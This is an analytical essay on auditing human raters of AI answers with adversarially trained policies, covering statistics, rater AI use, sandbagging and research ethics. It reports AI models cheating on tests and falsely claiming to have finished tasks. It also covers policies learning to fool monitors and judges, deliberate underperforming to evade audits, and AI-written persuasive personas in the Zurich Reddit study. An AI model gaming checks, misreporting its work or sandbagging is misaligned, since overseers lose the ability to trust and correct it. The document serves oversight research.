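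Some of the more serious reports from 2026 involve automatic grading. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures don't show why the models behaved this way. Software usually grades this kind of work in training, so human raters may have had little to do with the behavior.

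GPT-4o is therefore the only one of these deployed cases where a developer has named human ratings as a likely cause of harmful behaviour, and they were one of several causes.

### The pattern of errors and their number

Two overseers with the same error rate can have very different effects on training. The most direct recent evidence is a November 2026 study by Wong and colleagues. They used monitors, which are programs that flag suspected cheating during training so that the software can penalize it. Some were realistic, either a language model acting as a judge or a probe of the policy's internal activity. The researchers also made artificial monitors by flipping some of the true labels at random, so that the monitors were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time and their mistakes had no pattern.

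The artificial monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did at least as well as realistic monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. The policy learned to write responses that the realistic monitors misjudged.

The researchers' figures show why random errors are tolerable. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and cheating secured all 3.5. With a 3-point penalty and a monitor that was right 90% of the time, cheating earned an average of

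3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and drew an undeserved penalty 10% of the time, so it earned

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work therefore still scored higher. By the same calculation, cheating should score higher under a monitor with 70% accuracy, by 1.4 points to 0.65, but that monitor matched or beat the realistic ones.

Some of what the policy learned against one judge also worked on others. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. This gives the audit some support, because it suggests that judges share weaknesses and that a search against one can reveal problems in another. However, all of the judges were automatic, and the policy was a single small model. People may share fewer weaknesses with each other than language models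 do, or different ones.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper by researchers at AISI, makes a related argument about AI systems that do safety research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are concentrated where review is weakest, even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone. The paper adds that AI systems may make different mistakes from human researchers, ones that reviewers have little practice spotting.

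Training can make the remaining mistakes more concentrated among those that raters miss, even as the answers improve. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 90 obvious mistakes, of which raters catch 90%, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Raters miss 9 of each kind, so the false positive rate (the share of mistakes they miss) is 18%. If training removes 80 of the obvious mistakes, 10 of each kind remain, and raters miss 1 obvious mistake and 9 subtle ones. The false positive rate rises to 50%, although the number of missed mistakes falls from 18 to 10.

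A rising false positive rate therefore does not by itself show that training has taught a model to mislead people. Wen and colleagues' result is stronger evidence, because correctness did not improve and the same wrong answers became more convincing. But if someone repeated the human study with Chandna and colleagues' corrected model, the false positive rate could rise simply because the model made fewer mistakes that are easy to spot. The researchers would need to report the total number of wrong answers people accepted as well as the rate.

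The AISI researchers suggest an exercise in which one team instructs an AI agent to hide errors in a body of research and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would produce a catalogue of errors that get past review. In Wen and colleagues' terms, hiding errors on instruction is intended sophistry. The agent will choose errors it predicts reviewers will miss, and these may differ from the errors that training on reviewers' approval would leave behind. The catalogue would be useful either way, but how well it predicts the errors from ordinary training depends on how similar the two kinds are, which nobody has measured.

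### Running both kinds of training side by side

None of these studies trained an ordinary policy and an adversarial one against the same raters and compared the errors they found. A direct comparison would use the same starting model, tasks, raters and amount of training for both. The reading questions would suit this comparison if both the policy and the reward model saw the full passage. The set should include easy and very hard questions, because the two kinds of training may find similar errors only when the policy can't succeed honestly.

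The researchers should run the adversarial training first and write down the weaknesses it exploits before anyone looks at the ordinary policy, because it would be too easy to see a match afterwards. People who do not know which policy produced each answer would then label each wrong answer that raters accepted with a type of error, such as an invented quotation or a gap in the reasoning.

Two ordinary runs will also differ in the errors they find, so the baseline for the overlap between an adversarial run and an ordinary one is the overlap between two ordinary runs. If two ordinary runs share 60% of their errors by type, and an adversarial run shares 50% with an ordinary one, the audit predicts the next ordinary run's errors almost as well as another ordinary run would. If the adversarial run shares only 10%, it has mostly found different errors.

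A repair test would be more telling than a list. The researchers would teach one group of raters to recognize the adversarial policy's tricks and leave another group untrained. Both groups would judge wrong answers from the ordinary policy and from the starting model. Let E be the ordinary policy's false positive rate minus the starting model's, so that E measures how much harder training has made the errors to catch. Then

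coverage = 1 − E(taught raters) / E(untrained raters)

Subtracting the starting model's rate matters because taught raters may simply become more suspicious of everything. In Wen and colleagues' study, untrained raters accepted 65.1% of the ordinary policy's wrong answers and 41.0% of the starting model's. Suppose that taught raters accept 50% and 36%. E would then fall from 24.1 points to 14, so the coverage, or the share of the damage from ordinary training that the adversary's lessons removed, would be about 42%.

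Detecting a change of that size with 80% probability would take about 730 independent judgements of wrong answers in each of the four combinations. At three minutes each, that is roughly 150 hours, about as much human time as Wen and colleagues' whole study took. Adding the same number of right answers, to check how many the taught raters reject, would double the time. Judgements by the same person are not fully independent, so the number needed would be somewhat higher, and collecting ratings for the training runs would take additional time.

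If coverage were high, a developer would be justified in using adversarial training to prepare raters for an ordinary run. If it were low, the developer would learn more from a trial run of ordinary training, with better judges checking the results. Repeating the test with several ordinary runs would also show whether one run reliably predicts the next.

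## What an audit's result can and cannot show

If raters accept far more wrong answers from an adversarial policy than from an ordinary one, they have a weakness that training can exploit, even if the search found it clumsily or by luck. This result applies only to the raters, instructions and time limit tested. The comparison with an ordinary policy is necessary because raters who err at random will accept a few wrong answers from any policy.

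If the adversary fails, the raters may be hard to fool, or the adversary may just be bad at fooling people. Researchers who attack image classifiers have the same problem. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes trying the attack on a modified task where a successful attack certainly exists. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the real task is no evidence of safety. Auditors can similarly check whether the adversary finds weaknesses that raters are known to have. They can also install a flaw elsewhere in the oversight pipeline and check whether the adversary finds it, for instance by giving raters a search tool that wrongly confirms any quotation containing a date.

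### How many judgements an audit needs

Suppose raters independently judge 300 wrong answers from an adversarial policy and reject them all. If their true false positive rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.0099. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

That limit applies to one policy. Another training run might produce a policy that finds a trick this one missed, so to assess the whole search, the auditors should count runs instead of answers. If ten independent runs all fail, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 26% on the chance that the next run succeeds. That figure doesn't apply to a stronger model or a longer search.

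Detecting a change takes more data. In one of Wen and colleagues' reading experiments, people accepted 41% of the starting model's wrong answers. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 51%, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs this many wrong answers in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.41 × 0.59 + 0.51 × 0.49) / 0.10² ≈ 386

Detecting a five-point rise would take about four times as many wrong answers as detecting a ten-point rise. Wen and colleagues had far fewer. They measured false positive rates on 200 questions per task, on which the two models were either both right or both wrong. Both were wrong on about half of these, which left about 100 wrong answers per model. With one judgement of each answer, that is enough to detect a rise of roughly 20 points, and the rises they found were between 18 and 24 points. A study of that size would miss a ten-point rise about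 70% of the time.

These figures assume that every judgement is independent, but some people are more trusting than others, so one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. If ten raters judge 50 items each and the correlation between one rater's verdicts is 0.05, the 500 judgements are worth only

500 / (1 + 49 × 0.05) ≈ 145

independent ones. Giving the same people more items soon stops helping, because ten raters with this correlation can never supply more than 200 independent judgements. Fifty raters judging ten items each would supply about 345 for the same number of verdicts. The correction also weakens the first result. If ten raters had judged the 300 rejected answers, 30 each, the upper limit would be about 2.4% instead of 1%.

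The loss is smaller when every rater judges both policies, because a trusting rater then raises both rates. Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate on the two models. The increase was clear for the 35 readers (p = 0.003 with either reward) but barely significant for the ten programmers (p = 0.049).

### Test conditions and real rating work

Wen and colleagues paid raters more for correct verdicts. A developer can do this only for questions with an answer key, which most ordinary rating work lacks, so raters in an audit may have more reason to be careful than ordinary raters do. They also tried only one time limit per task, did not compare more and less capable raters, and asked only whether an output was right or wrong. The rates they measured might not apply to people who have one minute, or who compare two replies side by side.

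People also seem to check more carefully when someone is watching. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, participants searching for targets on a screen missed fewer targets while being videotaped, although the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). Telling raters to expect deception could also make them check more carefully, besides making them reject more good answers.

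The share of wrong answers in the test matters more. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of all the cases the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the cancers among the test cases. Six of them later read only the 100 test cases, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory and missed 12% of the cancers.

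The two settings differed in other ways, and the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues think motivation was, if anything, higher in the clinic, where real patients seemed to be at stake. But the videotape result suggests that being observed might have made the radiologists more attentive in the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the same pattern in airport security officers and in drivers watching for hazards, and reports that it has been hard to reduce.

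An audit in which half of the answers are wrong may overstate how well raters catch errors in their everyday work, where fewer answers are wrong. The problem should grow as models improve and errors become rarer. Wen and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of right and wrong outputs for most of their sample and later reweighted the results to match the models' real accuracy. Reweighting corrects the averages but can't show how people would have judged if they had expected fewer errors.

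The examples a company uses to train its raters can change what they miss. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran contests with 290 people on a site where the public labels medical images. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the images that needed labels. These were mixed with practice images, for which people learned the right answer after responding. When 20% of the practice images were cancerous, individuals missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells that needed labels. When half were, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. With 20% cancerous practice images, pooled yes-or-no votes still missed 28%, and networks trained on those votes missed 24%, so most of the bias passed into the trained model.

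Auditors who plant errors also decide how obvious to make them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's scores for teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the scores. The experts caught 29% of two-point alterations, 41% of three-point alterations and 55% of four-point alterations, so the overall detection rate depended on the mix of sizes. They also tended to notice a bad score without acting on it. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a wrong score and 17% after seeing a correct one. The verdict that enters the reward is what matters for training, so an audit should record that verdict as well as whether the rater had doubts.

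The mammogram study's method could avoid several of these problems. Test cases were mixed into the radiologists' ordinary work, and none of the radiologists reported recognizing one. A developer could likewise occasionally add an adversarial answer to its raters' normal queue, with the usual pay and time limit. At one per hundred ratings, testing 386 wrong answers from each of two policies would take 77,200 ratings, which is a lot for an academic study but perhaps not for a company that collects ratings all year.

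### Raters who ask a chatbot

Researchers who recruit raters online have to ask whether the judgements come from people or from chatbots. The most direct evidence is fairly reassuring. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their work on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. They had used ChatGPT for 1% of their 712,930 submissions. The share completed with help from any chatbot may be higher, because most of these people also used other chatbots, which the researchers could not see.

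An audit could still happen to recruit a rater who relies heavily on assistance. In the Prolific records, 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Ten raters drawn at random from such a group would include at least one of these heavy users about 40% of the time. Assistance was also more common in longer and better-paid tasks, and judging answers about long passages for good pay is such a task. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) puts reported use at close to a third in text-heavy crowd work.

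The share of participants who likely use AI can differ greatly between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two sites in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged likely AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, based on copying and pasting and on participants' own admissions.

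Some respondents may be AI agents. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and classified 11% to 16% of those on Mechanical Turk as automated, compared with at most 1% elsewhere. Gordon works for Prolific, which made the detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector classified all 249 surveys in a trial correctly. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports much higher figures, with 6% to 41% of participants failing its tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Careless people might also fail such tests online, which could explain part of the gap, but the two studies disagree too much for an auditor to assume that either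 is right.

Suppose people accept 40% of an adversary's wrong answers and a chatbot would accept 10%. If 8% of the verdicts come from chatbots, the measured rate will be 37.6%, close to the rate for people alone. If 83.7% do, it will be about 15%, and human raters will look much harder to fool than they are. An audit could also overstate how often people are fooled, because raters who use AI may be careless in other ways. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users answered a simple comprehension question correctly 67% of the time, compared with 91% for everyone else, perhaps because they clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them.

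Raters usually give their verdict with a click, which makes AI use hard to detect. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), researchers who had noticed AI-written responses most often recognized them by their writing style, which a click doesn't show. About half of the AI-assisted submissions on Prolific involved choices, ratings or exact answers, but the site's detector checks only open-ended text. Raters also risk little by cheating. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions where the instructions visibly banned AI, and researchers had paid for all of them.

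Wen and colleagues asked raters for written reasons and dropped trainees whose reasons read like ChatGPT output. They also disabled copying in the programming task, though a rater could still photograph the screen. Disabling copy and paste can backfire. When Xu and Malkin did so on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected AI use in at least 27.5% of cases, and 29.4% of the responses were useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

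Screening out every AI user may be a mistake if the developer's regular raters consult chatbots too, because their habits are part of the pipeline. Testing those regular raters avoids guessing how well a crowd represents them. It also matters because Gordon and colleagues found that differences in the quality of human respondents between types of platform were several times larger than the effects of automated respondents or AI help.

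### When the answer key is wrong

A limit of 1% is meaningful only if the answer key is wrong much less than 1% of the time. Suppose six of the 300 answers marked wrong in the key are actually right. Raters who make no mistakes will accept those six, and the auditors will report a false positive rate of 2%.

Adversarial training can make this worse, because the policy earns reward for any answer that raters approve and the key marks as wrong. It may learn to seek out questions where the key is mistaken, and the auditors would then count its correct answers as deceptions. Wen and colleagues' reading questions could be vulnerable to this, because the most tempting wrong answer is also the most likely to be defensible.

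Experts disagree even when later events reveal the correct answer. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of how many cancers radiologists miss range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the person rechecking an old scan knows that a cancer appeared afterwards. An auditor should therefore take the wrong answers that raters accepted, mix them with right ones, and have a new expert judge them without seeing the answer key or the raters' verdicts.

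### A model that holds back

A successful attack shows that the raters can be fooled, however hard the model tried, but a failed attack is reassuring only if the model did its best. A model that underperforms can therefore make weak oversight look sound. A misaligned model might underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, to keep the raters' weaknesses available for later. A model that has learned to be honest might also underperform, because it may be reluctant to write deceptive answers or poor at writing them.

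Shlegeris and Greenblatt replied in 2023 that training can usually overcome this, because it rewards the model for fooling the raters instead of just asking it to. If the model uses a trick in one answer per thousand, 100,000 training answers will contain about 100 examples to reinforce. They expected training to work in most important settings, except where the behaviour is so rare that it never comes up in training. Their example is a secret phrase that a model would use to signal to its own copies. If the model produced the phrase once in ten million answers, a run of 100,000 would have about a 1% chance of containing it. They added that auditors sometimes only need to estimate what a model could do, for instance by extrapolating from trends across models, without getting it to do it.

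Later experiments partly support this reply. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned to underperform could resist reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities. However, monitors detected these models, and supervised training on good examples quickly recovered the hidden abilities.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors can tell which models are deliberately underperforming. One team trained two of five models to do worse than they could on certain tests. A second team investigated for 160 hours and classified one of the five correctly. After a further 80 hours in which it was allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly. Yet training on a single correct answer from the test in question restored full performance in both underperforming models. The same training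 sometimes improved the other models too, so it was not a reliable way to detect sandbagging. Auditors may therefore be able to remove sandbagging without being able to detect it.

This remedy doesn't fit an audit of raters very well. A "correct" example would be a wrong answer that fools the raters, and the audit is needed because nobody has a full list of those. Auditors could start with tricks they already know, but Taylor and colleagues found that examples from other tests did not restore performance on the test where a model was holding back. Teaching a model one known trick might likewise leave the others hidden. The models in that study had been trained directly to underperform, on questions with clear answers, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reasons for holding back could be harder to correct.

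By 2025 Shlegeris sounded less confident. In Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, Shlegeris and a co-author say they are "highly uncertain" about how hard sandbagging is to prevent. They expect training to stop it easily in some domains and see little hope in others, but think countermeasures would lower the risk substantially. For now, a failed search by a model that might be sandbagging is weaker evidence than the number of rejected answers suggests.

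### Auditing again after a fix

After an audit finds a weakness, the developer might train its raters to recognize the trick or change their instructions. Testing the repair requires a new search for attacks, not just a rerun of the old one. Suppose raters accept 50% of wrong answers that contain invented page references and 35% of those with long chains of reasoning. The adversary will learn to use page references because raters accept those answers more often. After the developer trains the raters, they accept only 10% of the answers with page references. Rerunning the old attack would give a worst case of 10%, but a new search would find the long chains of reasoning, which raters still accept 35% of the time.

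Similarly, Gleave and colleagues' runners resisted the old adversary after retraining but lost to a new one. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* explains that each training technique in the Codenames experiment made up for a different set of flaws in the overseer, so repairing one flaw left others in place.

The new search also needs new raters. The original raters have seen the adversary's work and may have learned which answers were wrong, so they are probably warier than new recruits would be. The new raters should get exactly the training that the developer plans to give everyone. A new model also requires another search, even if the raters stay the same.

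Repeated testing makes a false pass more likely. An audit with 80% power misses a real weakness one time in five. If a developer keeps making repairs that don't fix the weakness and stops at the first clean result, the chance of a clean result within five rounds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. To judge the final result, readers need to know how many rounds came before it.

A credible audit would report:

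- the raters' instructions, time limit, pay and tools, and the share of wrong answers they saw
- the model, the reward, the number and length of the training runs, and how many planted flaws the adversary found
- how many wrong answers raters accepted and how many right ones they rejected, with margins of error that allow for several judgements by one person
- where the raters came from, how the auditors checked for AI use, and the results with and without suspected cases
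- who settled the right answers, and how many successful attacks survived a second check
- what the auditors did to make the model try its hardest
- every earlier round, including the failures that led to a fix

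## The ethics of deceiving raters to test them

Making an audit more realistic often means telling raters less. Raters who don't know that an answer is a trap will judge it as they judge everything else in the queue. Auditors withhold this information so they can measure that everyday judgement, but withholding it is also the main reason to object to the audit.

The objection is that a developer deliberately trains a system to mislead people and then tests it on workers who may depend on the pay. If pay depends on accuracy, the deception costs them money. Wen and colleagues paid readers half as much for a wrong verdict as for a correct one. At those rates, the rise in wrong verdicts with one of their trained models would cut average pay by about 10%.

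Deceiving raters may wrong them even if they lose no money. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish outcome harm, which is a bad result for the person, from process harm, which manipulation causes simply by undermining someone's reasoning. Safeguards can prevent most outcome harm in an audit, but a successful attack may cause process harm by design. After the audit, the developer also has a model that is good at making wrong answers look right, and a collection of the wrong answers that deceived people most effectively.

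Supporters of these tests can reply that ordinary training may exploit the same rater errors without anyone noticing, in a model that millions of people use. Someone who gets convincing but wrong advice about medication faces much more harm than a few dozen raters who agree to spend an afternoon judging doubtful answers about a novel. Raters' job is also to catch wrong answers, and the models they rate produce many of these even without adversarial training.

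This defence depends on the audit finding errors that gentler methods would miss, and nobody has measured whether it does. Bias studies that use existing ratings deceive no one, so a developer should probably run those first and use an adversary only for the questions they leave open.

### When researchers may mislead people

The professional code for American psychologists contains a similar requirement. Psychologists may deceive participants only if the study has significant value and no effective method without deception is feasible. They may never deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, at the latest when data collection ends, and let people withdraw their data. They must also take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know participants have, so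 auditors should tell raters which answers were wrong, not just that some were.

The main US government rules on research with people, known as the Common Rule, are in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Researchers normally need informed consent, but an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews such research, can waive it only if the study involves no more risk than daily life or a routine examination and would be impracticable without the waiver. The waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and researchers should give participants more information afterwards whenever appropriate.

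Brief, harmless tasks with adults who agree in advance are mostly exempt from the Common Rule. A deceptive study qualifies only if participants are told beforehand that they will be unaware of or misled about its nature or purposes, and agree to this. According to guidance from a federal advisory committee, published by HHS (2017), the exemption could cover students working on a word puzzle that, unknown to them, has no solution. It would not cover a simulated dating app on which a researcher posing as a prospective date always rejects them, even if they had agreed to some deception, because many would feel humiliated by the rejection and again by the debriefing.

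An audit with reading questions is closer to the puzzle. The committee accepts the stress of a timed task, anxiety about performance and boredom. But giving each rater a gullibility score in the debriefing would make the audit more like the dating app.

The committee also expects the intervention to take no more than a few hours on a single day. An afternoon of reading questions would meet that limit. The most realistic design is probably to add one misleading answer per hundred to raters' normal queue, but this would exceed the limit because it would run for several months.

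An audit may involve less deception than the objection suggests. The exemption's condition concerns deception about the nature or purposes of the research. If raters know that some answers may be deliberately misleading and that their task is to spot them, a wrong answer misleads them about the novel but not about the study, like a tempting wrong option in an exam. Auditors do deceive raters about the research when they present the test as ordinary rating work.

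### Whether a company's raters are research participants

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. An audit that a company pays for itself will often fall outside the rule, though state or foreign law may still apply. The rule would cover the same audit if a university laboratory ran it on a federal grant.

Where the Common Rule does apply, it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, for example by interacting with them. In ordinary rating work, the developer arguably collects information only about the model's answers. But in an audit, the developer measures how often the raters make mistakes, so the raters seem to be human subjects.

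The definition of research leaves more room for argument. A company could call a test of its own raters quality control, but the same test would be research if it were designed to learn about raters in general. The raters would have the same experience either way, so the distinction is a poor guide to how the company should treat them.

Employment also makes consent less free. Under the Common Rule, participants can refuse or stop without penalty, and review boards must ensure additional safeguards for people vulnerable to undue influence, including the economically disadvantaged. A contractor who hopes for more work from the developer may not feel able to refuse, even if the consent form promises no penalty. An outside organization could recruit the raters and withhold their names from the developer, so the developer wouldn't learn who had declined.

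The psychologists' ethics code allows some workplace studies without consent. They must concern job or organizational effectiveness, pose no risk to anyone's employability and protect confidentiality. An audit whose results could reach a rater's manager would not qualify.

### Two studies that misled participants with approval

Musaffar and colleagues ran their trivia experiment in person with IRB approval. They told the students to form an opinion of the AI assistant but did not tell them that it would start trying to lower their scores after ten rounds. The students saw the correct answer after every round, so the assistant's lies could not leave them with lasting false beliefs about the trivia.

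Google DeepMind's manipulation studies used more elaborate deception. Akbulut and colleagues told participants in the investment and health studies that they were testing new AI platforms. In the policy studies, participants believed that the researchers were working with local non-profit groups and that they could donate some of their bonus ($3 in the US) to one. The researchers had invented the groups, the investment funds and the food supplements. An internal review board, chaired by independent academics, supervised the studies.

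Each session ended with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that the participant had understood the debriefing. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, but acknowledge that avoiding harm makes the results less like real life.

An independent chair partly addresses the concern that a company is judging its own research. The Common Rule requires review boards to have at least one member with no other connection to the institution, and it bars members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest. A developer could adopt both rules voluntarily.

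### The University of Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich experimented on Reddit users who had not agreed to take part. They posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, without telling the users, the volunteer moderators or Reddit. According to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the researchers found the AI three to six times more successful than people at changing minds.

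The AI accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Another model inferred users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts so the comments could be tailored to them. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes instructions in which the researchers falsely told that model the users had given informed consent.

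An ethics committee had reviewed the project. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers submitted four studies for review in April 2024. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding, and according to Retraction Watch the researchers did not follow it. *META*, by the moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), adds that the researchers switched from arguments based on values to personalized ones without consulting the committee again.

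The researchers told the moderators about the study in March 2025. The moderators, who said they would have refused permission for it, filed a complaint asking the university to oppose publication, review how it had approved the study, apologize publicly and require moderators' permission for such experiments in future. They then told the forum's users on 26 April.

The researchers argued that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone. That method cannot measure whether an AI comment changes a real user's mind, but it weakens the claim that the research required a secret experiment.

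In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler rejects the idea that deceiving people in online communities without their consent is low risk. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether users will still trust that they are talking to people. An audit could similarly damage trust if raters began to suspect that every odd answer was a test.

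The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, saying that the study yielded important insights and that its risks were minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers then apologized, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The university promised to investigate, and its ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

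In the Horizons interview, the bioethicist Samia Hurst says a committee should waive consent only if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth the intrusion. Researchers should then debrief people as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' authorization. The fake trauma counsellor would probably have kept the study from qualifying as low risk, but Hurst admits that a committee might not have foreseen it.

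Auditors who train an adversarial policy also cannot foresee what tricks it will learn. A review board could approve an audit about short stories and later find that the policy wins approval by describing a personal tragedy. The Zurich researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, so a team's own screening is not enough. Someone outside the team should check the attacks before raters see them, and the auditors should return to the board if the policy learns a kind of trick the board did not consider.

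### One design and what it costs

An audit could recruit 50 raters for one afternoon and ask them to judge answers about short stories, with three minutes for each answer. Some answers would come from an adversarial policy and some from an ordinary one.

When raters sign up, they would agree to take part in research on how people judge AI answers. They would learn that some answers may be deliberately misleading and that the researchers will withhold some details until the end. This safeguard probably reduces realism more than any other, because the warning itself can change how people judge. Auditors could obtain consent a few weeks earlier, so that the warning is less fresh in raters' minds. But auditors cannot measure how unwarned raters would behave without deceiving people who have not agreed to it. Comparing the two policies will be more informative than either false positive rate alone,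 because the same warning applies to both sets of answers.

Raters would receive the same pay for every adversarial answer, whatever their verdict. This should make the audit only slightly less realistic, because most ordinary rating has no answer key to base pay on. Some people might click through without reading, so the auditors could offer a small bonus for accuracy on a few ordinary questions. In an audit with two groups of 386 wrong answers, where raters accepted 41% of one group and 51% of the other, paying $3 for every verdict instead of only $1.50 for mistaken ones would cost about $530 more.

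The answers would be about invented stories rather than health, money or the rater's own life, and an outside reviewer would remove threats and distressing material. A rater who believes a false claim about a fictional journey comes to no harm. But people may check such claims less carefully than medical ones, and the audit cannot find tricks that depend on fear. Its result would therefore be weak evidence of how easily raters can be deceived about medical advice, and could overstate or understate the risk.

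At the end of the afternoon, the researchers would explain the purpose of the study and give every rater the same list of wrong answers with corrections. A short quiz, like the one in DeepMind's studies, could check that the raters had understood. They would see their own scores only if they asked. The debriefing makes these raters unsuitable for another audit. They might also warn colleagues who have not yet taken part, so the sessions should be close together.

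Raters would be harder to debrief if the audit planted misleading answers in their normal queue. Telling one rater early could reveal the test to everyone, so the explanation might have to wait months, until data collection ended. The developer would also have to keep judgments of the planted answers out of its training data, or the reward model would learn from mistakes the auditors had caused.

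After the debriefing, raters could withdraw their data and keep their pay. Those fooled most often might be the most likely to withdraw, which would make the group look harder to fool. Suppose 25 raters accept 60% of the wrong answers and 25 accept 20%, for an average of 40%. If five of the more trusting raters withdraw, the average falls to about 38%. The auditors can report the number of withdrawals and calculate limits on the full group's average. Assuming that those five accepted either none or all of the wrong answers gives a range of 34% to 44%.

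### Who should learn of a weakness

The raters have a strong claim to know what the audit found, since they supplied the evidence and can use the findings to avoid repeating their mistake. Other developers may hire similar people and have the same problem. The public may share the raters' weakness and would benefit from a warning.

A warning could also help a fraudster, depending on how much detail it gives. Telling people that invented page references make wrong answers more believable helps readers protect themselves and gives a fraudster little. Hundreds of tested examples, or the settings that produced them, would be more useful to an attacker. A developer could publish the type of weakness, its measured effect and any remedy, and share the examples only with researchers who agree to protect them. The developer might also delay publication briefly while it retrains its raters, as software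 companies do while they fix a flaw. But it can't retrain everyone who shares the weakness, so a long delay mostly leaves people unprepared.

In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) announced that DeepMind was publicly releasing all the materials needed to run studies with people using the same methods. This decision was easier because the researchers had prompted an existing model rather than trained a new one to manipulate people. King adds that DeepMind is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically when the stakes are higher, such as in conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

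The case against releasing a trained adversarial policy is stronger than the case for it. Release would let other researchers check the audit, but the policy's skill at deceiving raters may carry over to other tasks, as fabrication did for the AI prosecutors trained on Old Bailey trials. Outside researchers could instead test the policy on the developer's computers. Once the oversight process has been repaired, searching for new attacks is more informative than rerunning the old one, so the developer loses fairly little by deleting the policy after others have checked the result.

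The stand-in model needs similar protection because anyone who has it can train a new adversary against it or use it to pick the most persuasive of several replies, as in the UK political experiments.

The developer needs to decide separately whether to release any of this, preferably with advice from people who did not work on the audit. Approval from an ethics board would not settle the question. Under the Common Rule, a board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge among a study's risks, so it can approve the rating sessions without considering what someone might later do with the policy.

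### Ranking and dismissing raters

Individual scores are too unreliable to show a developer which of its raters are weakest. Suppose 50 raters are equally easy to fool, and each has a 40% chance of accepting any given wrong answer. If each judges 20 wrong answers, the worst scorer will typically accept about 65% of them and the best about 17%, just by luck.

Dismissing the raters with the worst scores would also do little to fix a weakness that most people share, because their replacements would probably have it too. Raters who feared for their jobs might reject anything unusual, which would lower the false positive rate but make the ratings worse. Others might refuse to take part or withdraw their data, leaving the auditors with an unrepresentative group.

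The developer has a legitimate interest in whether its raters are competent, particularly if they judge medical or legal answers. It can test this openly, using answers with ordinary mistakes and enough questions to score each person reliably. The adversarial audit should give managers only group results, and the developer should promise this in the consent form before raters see the first answer.
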